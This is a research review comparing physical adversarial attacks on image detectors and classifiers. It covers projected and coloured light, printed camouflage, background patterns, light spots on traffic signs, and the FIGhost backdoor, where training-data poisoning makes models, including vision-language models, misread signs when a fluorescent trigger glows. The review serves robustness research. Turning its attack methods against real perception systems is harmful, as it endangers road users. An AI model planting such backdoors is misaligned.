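*Breaking the Illusion* reports a discrepancy of up to 64% between real and digital tests in its experiments with a coloured lamp, not its brightness tests. YOLOv3 scored 0.40 in one real scene under coloured light but 0.14 in the closest digital imitation, so the patch looked much more powerful in software than it was. This compares only one pair of images, so it doesn't show how large the gap usually is.

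The researchers trained a small neural network on 23 images to find the software adjustments that best reproduced the lamp's effect. Although they had added only one lamp, the network had to change hue, brightness, contrast and saturation together, and the result still didn't match the photograph. This is probably because a hue adjustment moves every colour around the colour wheel, so a bright red becomes a bright blue, whereas a blue lamp makes a red surface nearly black.

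In tests across the full range of lamp colours, the printed global patch failed between about 200 and 300 degrees on the colour wheel, which covers the blues and violets. The digital version showed only slight disturbances, between 150 and 200 degrees. YOLOv3 performed steadily in the real scene without the patch, so the lamp alone did not cause the change.

The local patch performed worst under reds and magentas, but hue may not be the only cause. The detector's confidence in the bottle was 0.35 with the lamp's hue set to 42 degrees and 0 at 43 degrees. Most people can't see a one-degree change in hue, and it should not matter to a detector, so something else must have changed between the two settings. It was perhaps the lamp's brightness, which the researchers say varied with its colour.

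### Camouflage in 20 virtual scenes

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, tested printed patterns on a larger scale by rendering them. Their AttackScenes dataset contains 10 indoor and 10 outdoor virtual scenes, each with 18 camera positions and three levels of illumination, which gives 1,080 images for each design. The patterns covered parts of a virtual person's clothing and accessories and were intended to make Faster R-CNN label the person as a dog or a bird. The researchers tested two versions of the detector, one using the image-processing network VGG-16 and the other using ResNet-101, and computed patterns for each.

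The table gives the share of images in which the detector still found the person.

| Network and design | Darkest | Middle | Brightest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, standing, no pattern | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| VGG-16, standing, 3 patterns | 64% | 36% | 18% |
| VGG-16, standing, 8 patterns | 15% | 3% | 2% |
| VGG-16, sitting, 8 patterns | 60% | 47% | 32% |
| ResNet-101, standing, no pattern | 99% | 99% | 100% |
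| ResNet-101, standing, 3 patterns | 73% | 69% | 70% |
| ResNet-101, standing, 8 patterns | 10% | 9% | 13% |
| ResNet-101, sitting, 8 patterns | 49% | 57% | 62% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the attack is generally weaker in the dark because the camera captures the patterns badly. The attack on VGG-16 was weaker in the dark, and the effect was large with three patterns. For ResNet-101, lighting made almost no difference to the attack on a standing person, and the attack on a sitting person was strongest in the dark. Poor capture can't be the whole explanation, since it would affect both networks. Tests without the patterns show that darkness caused hardly any errors by itself.

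The share of the person covered by the patterns mattered more than the light. With VGG-16, a standing person wearing eight patterns in the darkest scenes was harder to detect than one wearing three in the brightest. A design that evades detection by a large margin can lose some contrast and still succeed, as the projected patterns did in dim light.

The researchers repeated the test with real people in five places. For VGG-16 and eight patterns, averaging their results over six poses gives detection rates of about 28% at the darkest light level, 23% at the middle level and 19% at the brightest. The published percentages are consistent with 18 photographs per pose at each level, or 108 per level. If so, the darkest and brightest levels differ by nine photographs, which could easily be chance.

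They also filmed volunteers walking towards the camera, and the detector found the person in 15% to 34% of frames, depending on the place. They report that the attack worked much better in brighter conditions and worse when the pattern was blurred. These two observations may be connected, since cameras use longer exposures in dim light, which blurs anything that moves. They give no lux values for the virtual or real scenes, so "darkest" could mean a dim room or a cloudy afternoon.

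### A patch that coloured light switches on

An attacker can also use coloured light to control what a printed patch does. The patch in *SwitchPatch* is meant to be harmless in ordinary light, to hide a stop sign when a torch of one colour shines on it, and to make the sign look like a traffic light under another colour. *SwitchPatch* optimises one printed pattern for all three outcomes at once. Each added outcome leaves fewer patterns that satisfy every condition, and in the paper's simulations the attack failed completely with eight outcomes.

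The torch adds a fixed amount of light, so the switch has less effect in bright surroundings, as a projection does. The table gives the results for YOLOv5 at the three times of day mentioned earlier.

| Time | Sign read correctly, torch off | Misread under one colour | Hidden under the other | All three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 p.m. | 97.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% |
| About 5 p.m. | 83.8% | 58.8% | 96.7% | 48.7% |
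| About 8 p.m. | 7.0% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 3.6% |

The failures in the last column have different causes at the two hours. At 2 p.m. the torch was too weak, although one colour still hid the sign about a fifth of the time. At 8 p.m. the detector already got the sign wrong 93% of the time with the torch off, so the patch almost never met the requirement to be harmless in ordinary light. For the same reason, the 73.1% at that hour is weak evidence of the attack's effect.

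In the designers' simulations, the attack's success rate fell steeply as the added light weakened. The attack on YOLOv3 succeeded in 84.7% of images with both colours at full strength, 10.2% with the colour values halved, and 0.3% with them at a quarter. But in the physical tests, the attack also failed when the torch was too strong, and the sign was no longer misread as a traffic light.

### A backdoor that fluorescent ink triggers

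*FIGhost* also uses a lamp as a switch, but it attacks the model through a backdoor, which is a weakness that the attacker plants during training. With an ordinary adversarial perturbation, the attacker has to search for a pattern that exploits a weakness the model picked up by accident. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds training images that contain a chosen mark, called the trigger, and labels them with the wrong answers that the model should learn to give. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

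The trigger can therefore be simple. In *FIGhost*, it is a red heart drawn in fluorescent ink that is invisible until the ultraviolet lamp is on. The attacker needs full control over training, for example by publishing a model that the victim downloads. The heart should have no special effect on a model without the backdoor. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not reveal the backdoor, since the detectors' average precision on normal signs fell by only 0.14%.

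The table gives the attack success rate for one detector and two vision-language models, each trained to read marked signs as stop signs.

| Ambient light (lux) | Faster R-CNN | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 96.2% |
| 2,000 | 92.3% | 95.2% | 91.4% |
| 3,000 | 88.5% | 90.4% | 83.7% |

The decline is slow for an attack that relies on a lamp of fixed power, and training probably explains much of this. The attackers photographed the glowing ink under different ambient light, used software to generate images for the light levels in between, and trained the model to respond to all of them. A backdoor attacker can make the model itself more tolerant of changes in light, while an attacker who only alters the object is limited to adjusting the pattern.

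The weather tests are harder to interpret. In sunny weather, the trigger fooled Faster R-CNN in 95.2% of cases, a higher rate than at 3,000 lux, even though a sign in direct sun can receive well over ten times as much light. The sign was probably in shade, or the researchers kept the ambient light near their usual 1,000 lux. Either way, the result doesn't show that the trigger works in full sun.

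### How large these effects are next to those for projected light

The table compares the printed designs with the stop-sign projection. In the camouflage rows, an attack counts as successful if the detector missed a standing person wearing eight patterns.

| Perturbation and model | Change in ambient light | Change in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on a stop sign, YOLOv3 | 120 to 600 lux | 100% to 17.8% |
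| Fluorescent trigger, backdoored Faster R-CNN | 300 to 3,000 lux | 100% to 88.5% |
| Patch lit by a coloured torch, YOLOv5 | 5 p.m. to 2 p.m. | 48.7% to 0.1% |
| Printed camouflage, VGG-16 | Darkest to brightest scene | 85% to 98% |
| Printed camouflage, ResNet-101 | Darkest to brightest scene | 90% to 87% |

The clearest difference is that brighter surroundings weakened every design that needed added light, while ordinary printed camouflage became more effective or barely changed. This agrees with the optics, and the contrast between the projection and the camouflage is too large to attribute to noise.

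The evidence does not support a more exact comparison. The camouflage results have no lux values and come mostly from rendered images. *Breaking the Illusion* reports light readings and uses YOLOv3, as the projection experiments do, but its brightest setting had half the illuminance of the dimmest setting in those experiments. It also kept the exposure fixed, and a camera that adjusted its exposure automatically would probably have restored the patch's effect. The backdoored models had been trained to respond to their trigger, so their tolerance of bright light can't be attributed to the ink.

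Direct sunlight is the largest gap in these tests of printed designs. The highest light reading in any of them is 3,000 lux, which is within the range of an overcast day. Full sun would not change the ratio between two inks, but it produces the hardest shadows and the strongest glare, and either could stop a pattern from working even if it had worked through every change in brightness.

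## How does the scene behind the object change the result?

Changing the scene behind an unaltered object can make a model misclassify it, and can also affect whether an attack works. On one benchmark, a classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 76% when researchers replaced matching backgrounds with random ones. Attackers can also leave the object unaltered and put the whole adversarial pattern behind it. There is much less evidence on whether a pattern on the object still works when the scene changes. Huang and colleagues varied light and background together, but in virtual scenes and without lux values.

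### How much ordinary recognition depends on the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how backgrounds affect object recognition, using a dataset called ImageNet-9. Its photographs come from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and are grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle. Each class has 450 test images, so random guessing is right 11% of the time. Software traced each object's outline, and the researchers pasted the object onto other backgrounds or removed the object from the scene.

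The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 classifier trained on unmodified photographs of the nine classes.

| Test image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% |
| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
| Object on a background from a different class | 71.2% |
| Background with the object's silhouette in black | 55.8% |
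| Background alone, with more background filling the gap | 43.6% |

The fairest comparison is between own-class and random-class backgrounds, because both involve cutting and pasting. Accuracy differs by 14.3 percentage points between them. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet depended less on the background, with a difference of only 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues found that neither its larger training set nor its finer classes explained much of this improvement.

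Misleading backgrounds caused a classifier to mislabel only about 3% of ordinary photographs. The researchers counted a photograph if the classifier mislabeled it, gave the same wrong answer for the background alone, and labeled the object correctly once it had a random background. This classifier, trained on a smaller set, mislabeled 14% of the photographs overall, so misleading backgrounds account for roughly a fifth of its errors.

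Far more often, the background helped. According to Xiao and colleagues, the same classifier needed the original background to classify about 35% of the images correctly. That figure is probably too high, because it counts every image that the classifier got wrong after the object was moved to a random background, and cutting and pasting causes some errors by itself. Even when the new background came from an image of the same class, this classifier's accuracy fell by 12 points.

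Classifiers make many more errors when someone chooses the background to cause them. For 87.5% of the objects, researchers found at least one background that made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. They searched many backgrounds for each object, so this is a worst-case error rate. But even a single background, the most misleading insect scene, made the classifier answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects.

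### Measurements on newer models

Newer models still depend on backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) used ImageNet-9 to test three image encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers. The encoders had the same architecture and learned from the same collection of images and captions, but their training methods differed. A simple classifier, trained on the original photographs, then used the numbers to choose among the nine classes. The last column below shows the loss on random backgrounds minus the loss on own-class backgrounds.

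| Training method | Loss with own-class background (points) | Loss with random background (points) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA | 5.95 | 17.21 | 11.26 |
| InfoNCE | 6.57 | 18.67 | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 7.03 | 18.09 | 11.06 |

LeVLJEPA lost the least accuracy overall, but SigLIP had the smallest difference once the effect of pasting was removed. The methods are too close to rank. All three differences fall within the range that Xiao and colleagues found six years earlier. However, the classifier on top may have learned some of its dependence on backgrounds from the original photographs.

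Accuracy also depends on how badly the object and background match. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, used software to fill the gaps and pasted in other objects. They ranked the new objects by how similarly ten trained classifiers represent their classes and the class of the original object. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the least related objects than for the most related. The decline appeared in all 35 models they tested, including CLIP, which learned from images and captions.

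That decline is an average. For some backgrounds, more often scenes of human surroundings than of nature, accuracy rose as the object became less related to the background. The result also depends on how resemblance is defined, since rankings based on language or on a dictionary of word relationships gave different curves.

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) shows how much the effect varies between objects. Li pasted eight kinds of object, always at the same size, onto eight kinds of background and compared the results with those for the same objects on plain grey. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for 20 ImageNet classifiers.

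| Object | Sky | Clouds | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | −5.5 | −4.2 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −1.3 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Cat | −6.2 | −8.0 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| Train | −2.1 | −1.8 | −3.6 | −3.8 | +1.3 |

Backgrounds affected some objects but hardly mattered for dogs. Unfamiliar backgrounds don't fully explain the pattern, because a building was the worst background for an airplane even though buildings appear in 37% of the airplane photographs in COCO, the dataset that supplied the images.

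Li then used these results to find the hardest overall way to give each object a different background, and tested it on other classifiers and new photographs. Average accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% when the same objects and backgrounds were paired at random. The weakest classifiers lost the most accuracy. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for more of the drop than any other combinations.

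*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that vision-language models often confuse an object's colour with that of its background. This could matter when coloured light reaches the surroundings as well as the object, but the study did not test any attacks.

### How a background can alter an attack

The background most directly affects the result by giving the model evidence about what the object is. A road and a post make "stop sign" more likely, while a shop window full of posters may point to another label. Bersch and colleagues found that six models identified the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. An attack that weakens the evidence from the object makes the model depend more on the background, which may point to the right label or a wrong one.

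Sometimes a model has enough evidence to identify an object and still gives the wrong answer. Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and combines information from all of them. In some of its errors, many squares still indicated the correct object. Re-ranking the answers with information from the squares raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the images they had analysed. However, in most of the additional errors on mismatched backgrounds, few squares indicated the correct object.

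The scene also affects the object's share of the image. A stop sign gets fewer pixels when the camera frames a whole street than when the sign and its post fill the picture. A pattern on the sign shrinks with it, and fine details can disappear when the software reduces the image to the model's input size. Li kept the object's size fixed, so this effect cannot explain the airplane results, and Bersch and colleagues still found a decline after correcting for object size. The flickering-light tests in *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) included simulated changes in distance, which also change the object's share of the image.

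A model can recognise an object by its outline even when a pattern covers the object's face. Mask-RCNN sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal shape alone, so a projected pattern might work better in front of a wall of similar brightness, where that shape is harder to see. This is plausible, but the composite images don't test it. Li blurred the pasted edges and, separately, trimmed them by one pixel, and neither change clearly affected the drop in accuracy. Marks left by cutting out the object are therefore an unlikely cause of the drop, but these tests provide little evidence about the effect of natural contrast between an object and its surroundings.

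A projector may also light part of the background by accident. *Projecting Trouble* (2018) reports that a classifier's output for a toy car varied even without an attack. The researchers switched the projected background from black to white to make the scene more uniform.

### When the background changes the exposure

Through auto-exposure, a bright or dark background can alter the pattern's pixel values even when the light on the object stays the same.

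The table again uses the stop sign under 120 lux of ambient light and 800 lux from the projector. In the first row, the brightest part of the pattern just reaches a pixel value of 255. The other rows cover hypothetical backgrounds that make the camera collect one eighth or four times as much light.

| Background | Light collected | Lit part of sign | Unlit part of sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
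| About as bright as the sign | Normal | 255 | 101 | 154 |
| Bright sky | 1/8 | 99 | 39 | 60 |
| Dark street | 4 times | 255 (saturated) | 190 | 65 |

The light ratio is 6.7 in every row, yet the difference in pixel values falls by more than half when the background is much brighter or darker than the sign. As with printed patterns, overexposure does more harm than underexposure, because saturation permanently removes the differences between the bright parts.

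Exposure also affects how well a model recognises an object without an attack. In *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019) simulated about 5,000 city scenes and the camera that recorded them, then trained Mask R-CNN to find cars. They measured the distance at which average precision fell to 0.5.

| Scene | Best exposure | Other exposures |
|---|---|---|
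| Bright | about 140 m | 125 m when too long, 100 m when too short |
| Dark | about 130 m | 35 m or less when too short |

In informal trials, Liu and colleagues also found that setting the exposure from the entire image gave poor results. A bright sky often led to a short exposure, which made cars in shadow harder to see. Setting the exposure from the centre of the image reduced this. They trained their networks on images from the simulated camera, so a network that had never seen badly exposed images might do worse.

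A bright sky behind a shaded sign could help or hinder an attacker, because it weakens both the adversarial pattern and the sign's own lettering and colour in the image. Which loss matters more depends on the model, and the car-detection results can't be used to test this because the simulated cars carried no adversarial pattern.

### A worked example with margins

The margin is a convenient way to combine these effects. It is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class, so the model is correct when the margin is positive. For a detector, the equivalent is the score minus the detection threshold.

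Suppose that the margin is a simple sum,

m = o + c − d

where o is the support from the object, c is the support from the context, and d is the damage from the perturbation. Context can help the true class or count against it, so c can be positive or negative. In the example below, the object contributes 3 and the perturbation takes away 4, in arbitrary units.

| Background | Context (c) | Margin without attack | Margin with attack | Outcome |
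|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street with a signpost | +2 | +5 | +1 | Attack fails |
| Plain wall | 0 | +3 | −1 | Attack succeeds |
| Shop window with posters | −4 | −1 | −5 | Wrong even without the attack |

The perturbation is identical in all three rows. It fails in front of the street because the context adds enough support to outweigh the damage, and it succeeds in front of the wall. The shop window should count towards the baseline error, because the model would have misread the sign even without the perturbation. The attack causes an error only if o + c is positive but smaller than d.

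In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) pasted birds onto land and water scenes while keeping each bird's position and size fixed. They tested three models that label an image by comparing it with written descriptions. When the descriptions were species names, switching between land and water changed the margin 1.39 to 1.67 times as much, on average, as switching between two scenes of the same type. Birds became easier to classify on their usual type of background and harder on the other type.

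The comparison also means that swapping one lake for another had a substantial effect, so describing a test background only as "water" or "street" leaves out much of what changes the margin.

Adding the separate effects of the background and the perturbation gives only an approximation, because changing the background can also change how much damage the perturbation does. This can happen because of exposure or object size, or because a model has learned to use one feature differently depending on another. *DECAF* (You, 2026) trained models on simple 3D scenes in which the object's colour affected the correct label. When the wall behind the object changed, the effect of the object's colour persisted in one task, disappeared in another and reversed in a third. The tasks were designed to produce these behaviours, so they show that models can learn such interactions but not how common they are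 in ordinary recognition.

### Attacks that alter only the background

An attacker can also make c strongly negative without changing the object. In *Attack Anything*, Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024) computed patterns that fill the area around objects and stop detectors from finding the objects. Each pattern is universal, meaning the same one goes behind every object.

They first tested the patterns digitally, replacing the backgrounds of COCO images while keeping the original pixels of the labelled objects. The table gives mean average precision, with random noise as a control.

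| Detector | Original background | Random noise | Pattern made for this detector | Pattern made for YOLOv5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 0.689 | 0.593 | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| YOLOv3 | 0.661 | 0.574 | 0.360 | 0.547 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.587 | 0.487 | 0.396 | 0.463 |

The pattern designed by Lian and colleagues lowered YOLOv5x's score much more than noise did. On Mask R-CNN, however, the same pattern lowered the score only 0.024 more than noise. They conclude that their patterns transfer well between models, but most of the drop on Mask R-CNN came from removing the natural background, which noise does too. The attack also tended to fail on objects surrounded by others, such as a phone held in front of people, perhaps because the surrounding objects left little room for the pattern.

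For the physical test, the researchers placed a bottle of cola in front of an LED screen displaying the pattern. The table gives the share of video frames in which each detector found the bottle.

| Detector | No pattern | Random noise | Pattern made for this detector | Pattern made for YOLOv5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 100% | 85.3% | 0% | 0% |
| YOLOv3 | 100% | 46.7% | 4.5% | 3.2% |
| Swin Transformer | 100% | 99.3% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
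| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 43.3% | 13.8% | 68.3% |

This is strong evidence that a background alone can hide an object at close range. The noise control is necessary because random noise also hid the bottle from two of the detectors in more than half of the frames. The YOLOv5x pattern hid the bottle from Faster R-CNN less often than noise did.

The screen may have worked partly by changing the camera's exposure, making the bottle darker in the image. The noise control accounts for this only if the noise was about as bright as the pattern. The results are also not broken down by screen brightness or ambient light.

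Lian and colleagues repeated the attack on YOLOv5 with other objects. At a score threshold of 0.25, the detector found a person in 1.6% of frames, an apple in 2.0% and a car in 4.5%, and never found a banana, an orange or a cup. The journal version, *Blind object detectors via transferable background adversarial attack* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2027), claims in its abstract that the method generalises across objects and models. It omits the earlier abstract's claim that the method generalises across tasks.

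In a 3D simulation, YOLOv3 found a car in every frame when the pattern covered the car, but in none when the pattern filled the background. The pattern therefore did not work like ordinary camouflage. The same background pattern had no effect on YOLOv5x, which found the car in every frame.

These attacks require control over most of what the camera sees around the object. That is feasible for a bottle on a table but much harder for a road sign, whose background changes as a vehicle approaches. A smaller patch beside the object works only within a limited distance. In Schack and colleagues' table-top tests, a patch lost its effect when its edge was more than about 400 pixels from the object's detection box.

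Tests on aerial images provide some evidence that detectors need separate tests for attacks on the object and attacks on its surroundings. Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, ranked detectors under several digital attacks. YOLOv5 came first on unaltered images and third when patches lay on the targets. It dropped out of the top five when the patches lay beside the targets or when the attack altered the background.

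### Does a pattern on the object survive a new background?

To find out whether a projected or printed pattern still works when the object moves to a different scene, researchers need to keep the pattern on the object fixed and change the background. Background-only attacks do not test this, even when they succeed.

*Adversarial Patch* (2017) claimed that a single printed patch could attack any scene and make a classifier ignore the other items in it. That would mean the patch reduces the margin so much that the rest of the scene hardly matters. This is plausible for a conspicuous patch aimed at a classifier that gives one label to the whole image, but less so for a faint projection that is barely strong enough to cause an error.

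Two experiments on traffic signs come close to a direct physical test of the background's effect, because the researchers moved an attack to new surroundings at about the same illuminance. When Lovisotto and colleagues took their stop-sign patterns from the lecture theatre to the road, the attack became less effective against the detectors but not against the classifiers. The background could explain this difference, since only the detectors processed the whole scene, but so could the moving camera and longer distances.

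Results from the infrared attack by Zimmer and colleagues suggest the opposite. Moving the attack from a basement to a car park made no difference against the detector but slightly weakened some of the attacks on the classifier. However, ten patterns per task are too few to measure a modest change.

Both teams' results suggest that strong attacks can still work after at least one change of surroundings. Each team tried only two places, so the results don't show how often this happens. A weaker attack could fail after a much smaller change, as the perturbation in the margin example does when a street replaces the plain wall.

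The simulation by Lian and colleagues is weak evidence that some camouflage depends on the scene. They rendered cars with three published camouflage designs on a plain grey background, and YOLOv3 found the cars in 98% to 100% of frames. But one of the designs cut the SSD detector's success from 88% to 18%, so grey backgrounds don't defeat camouflage in general. The researchers did not render the same cars in street scenes, so they can't rule out that the designs were simply weak against YOLOv3.

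Researchers can run more direct tests by reconstructing a real place in software. *AdvScene* (2026), for instance, describes a method for testing a fixed patch as the viewpoint, distance and scene context change.

### Studies that vary light and background together

Huang and colleagues provide the clearest example of varying both background and light level. Every virtual background in their AttackScenes dataset appears at every light level, which lets researchers separate the two effects.

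The published results by light level combine all the scenes, so they don't show whether brighter light helped the camouflage in some scenes and harmed it in others. The dataset also uses printed patterns and has no lux values, so it can't be used to determine how a background changes the illuminance at which a projected pattern fails.

The margin example suggests this change could be large. Suppose a projection reduces the margin by 6 units at 120 lux, 4 at 300 lux and 2 at 600 lux. The attack then works at 120 and 300 lux in front of the plain wall, where the sign starts with a margin of 3, but only at 120 lux in front of the street, where the margin starts at 5. These numbers are invented, but any attack that weakens gradually as ambient light increases should show the same pattern if context adds to the margin.

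No one appears to have tested this prediction in a physical experiment that combines several measured light levels with several backgrounds. Lovisotto and colleagues varied the light in one lecture theatre, and Schack and colleagues did so in one table-top scene. Biton and colleagues varied other factors but not the background.

Other tests changed light and background at the same time and did not separate their effects. When Hoory and colleagues moved their car from an underground car park into the midday sun, the scenery changed along with the light. Huang and colleagues filmed real people in several places, so the light, the background or the way the volunteers moved could have caused the differences in detection.

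## Can plain light cause errors without a crafted pattern?

Plain light can make a model misidentify an object, and in some experiments, errors attributed to a pattern would have occurred with the light alone. In *Projecting Trouble*, white light from a projector lowered a classifier's average score for a toy airplane from 1.000 to 0.151, and adding an optimised coloured square lowered it only to 0.133. In newer tests on vision-language models, navigation agents and robots, randomly chosen lighting also had large effects, though optimised lighting usually did considerably more damage.

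A light-based attack adds light to the scene and arranges that light in a pattern. Researchers can separate the two effects with a plain-light control, which uses the same source at the same average brightness but without the pattern. The pattern's contribution is the attack success rate minus the error rate under plain light.

Suppose a model misreads 2% of images in ambient light, 40% under plain projector light and 55% under the projected pattern. The pattern added 15 percentage points to the error rate, but someone who compared it only with ambient light would attribute 53 points to it.

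### Ten toys under white light

The first experiments in *Projecting Trouble* had no plain-light control. The researchers projected a black image with one coloured square onto a printed picture of a horse. They chose the square's colour and position with differential evolution, a search method that tries many candidates and builds new ones from the best. The classifier's score for "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. For a toy car, the score for "automobile" fell from 89% to 43%, and the classifier's top answer became "truck".

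For the second round, the researchers used ten toys, one for each class in CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled images 32 pixels wide. They photographed each toy in ambient light, under white projector light, under white light with a randomly placed square, and under white light with an optimised square. The table gives the classifier's average score for the correct class.

| Toy | Ambient light | White light | Random square | Optimised square |
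|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| Cat | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Deer | 0.999 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.473 |
| Dog | 0.993 | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.386 |
| Frog | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Truck | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.826 |
| Automobile, bird, horse, ship | 1.000 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across the six affected toys, white light alone accounted for about 97% of the average drop in score under the optimised square. It lowered the scores for the cat and the frog more than the optimised square did.

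The airplane's average probably understates the effect of white light. One of the 20 white-light photographs scored 0.997, while the median was 0.101, so the camera may have taken that picture before the light came on or the exposure settled. Without that photograph, the average would be about 0.11, lower than the optimised square's.

However, the experiment also understated the optimised square's strength, because the average reported for it covers all 200 candidates that the search tried, whereas an attacker would use only the best one. For the dog, the best candidate lowered the score to 0.123, far below the lowest white-light score of 0.390. But the best of 20 photographs with random squares reached 0.136, so the search did only slightly better than random trials.

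The square also filled only one of the 1,024 cells in the projected image, and the rest stayed white. A pattern that covers the whole object, like the stop-sign projection, can change far more of what the camera records. The results are therefore good evidence that plain light can cause errors, but they only weakly support the claim that patterns in general add little.

With one toy per class, we also can't tell whether some classes are more vulnerable or only those particular toys are. The researchers replaced the yellow car from the first round with a red one, and no light affected the red car's score. Most of the affected toys were small, but the truck was the largest of the ten.

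Scores also depended heavily on each toy's position, even without added light. The researchers moved each toy until its score was as high as possible and then recorded all four conditions without moving it again. The scores in ambient light barely varied, so chance doesn't explain the large drops. But a toy that the classifier recognises only from a favourable position may be unusually easy to disrupt.

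The search could place the square anywhere in the projected image, and the researchers found that lighting only the background, not the toy, could also significantly change the classifier's output, though they give no figures. A plain-light control should therefore light the same parts of the scene as the attack, including any background.

### Why OPAD's researchers saw no such effect

Gnanasambandam and colleagues state that most classifiers are robust to the brightness offset from a uniformly lit projector, but they give no error rates to support this. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

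One difference is resolution. VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the classifiers in most of the OPAD tests, normally receive images 224 pixels wide, with 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so more detail may survive a change in brightness. However, *Projecting Trouble* also tested its photographs on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the classifier's top answer changed when light was added. The paper reports no scores for this test because the toys had no exact match among ImageNet's labels, so some of these changes may have been from one wrong label to another.

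The choice of objects could also matter. White light had no effect on four of the ten toys, so a study with only a few objects could easily miss the problem. OPAD treats the object under plain grey light as the unattacked image. An object that was already misclassified under grey light would have been a poor target, so the researchers may have had no reason to include one.

Neither paper gives illuminance, so we can't tell whether the light levels differed. The projector in *Projecting Trouble* showed white rather than grey, but the researchers dimmed it with a filter.

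Calling the change an "offset" also oversimplifies it. A true offset adds the same amount to every pixel, but the effect of a real lamp depends on the surfaces and the camera, so a classifier that tolerates a true offset might still fail under a real lamp.

Both papers could therefore be right about their own objects and models, but researchers can't assume that plain light is harmless in a new experiment. *VIPA* starts its attack from the scene under plain grey projector light. If a classifier labels that scene correctly, the light alone hasn't caused an error, and a later error is more likely to come from the pattern.

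Larger, more recent models can also fail under lights that nobody designed to fool them. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used a Tesla's front camera to film a car with its emergency lights off for 15 seconds and on for 15 seconds. Several detectors recognised the car with confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off, but when the lights were flashing, the confidence of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and SSD fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. The problem occurred mainly in the dark. The experiment doesn't test steady light on an object, because emergency lights flash and shine into the lens.

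### A circle of sunlight or torchlight

A spot of light falls between plain light and a crafted pattern, because an attacker can choose its position and size but puts no design inside it. Hsiao, Huang and colleagues, in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous* (2024), searched for circular spots that would make classifiers misread traffic signs. They trained a neural network to simulate the spots and used the classifier's scores to estimate which way to move each one. They tested two classifiers for German signs and two for US signs.

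The table gives the attack success rate after the search queried the classifier 40 or 120 times per image. The researchers sorted the images into day and night by average lightness.

| Classifier | Day, 40 queries | Day, 120 queries | Night, 40 queries | Night, 120 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, first | 50.4% | 65.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| German signs, second | 49.2% | 60.9% | 85.6% | 93.4% |
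| US signs, first | 76.0% | 82.2% | 76.1% | 87.3% |
| US signs, second | 63.8% | 73.0% | 94.2% | 98.8% |

Hsiao and colleagues conclude that darkness made the attack stronger on German signs but not on US signs, and suggest that the US training data included more night images. But the second US classifier's error rate rose by about 26 percentage points at night, which doesn't support that conclusion. Image brightness is also only a rough guide to the time of day, because a dark sign can look dim at noon.

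The control in the main results is the unmodified image, which the classifiers label correctly 91.5% to 99.9% of the time. That rules out a high baseline error rate, but it doesn't show how often a randomly placed spot would cause a mistake. That rate could be very low. If each random spot had a 1.7% chance of fooling the classifier, and the attempts were independent, 40 attempts would produce an error for about half of the images. The results are therefore little help in judging the danger from a stray patch of sunlight.

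The success rate also varied with the shape of the spot. On 100 images of US signs, circles succeeded 63.2% of the time and triangles 29.5%, with 120 queries for each. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that circles did better because perfect circles were rare in the training images. But a triangle has more parameters to optimise, so the search may have needed more queries.

In the physical test, the researchers lit four real signs on a campus with reflected sunlight by day and a torch at night. They found a spot that fooled the classifier for every sign in both conditions. This is evidence that plain spots can cause errors on real signs. But the test didn't compare them with randomly placed spots, so it doesn't show how carefully an attacker would need to aim.

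### Random lighting and vision-language models

*When Lighting Deceives* does include a random-light control. The researchers used software to relight 300 photographs as if three lamps were shining on the scene. The control set the lamps' positions, brightness and spread at random, while the attack optimised these settings to cause errors. The table gives the accuracy of four versions of CLIP.

| Model | Original image | Random relighting | Optimised relighting | Optimised triangle |
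|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
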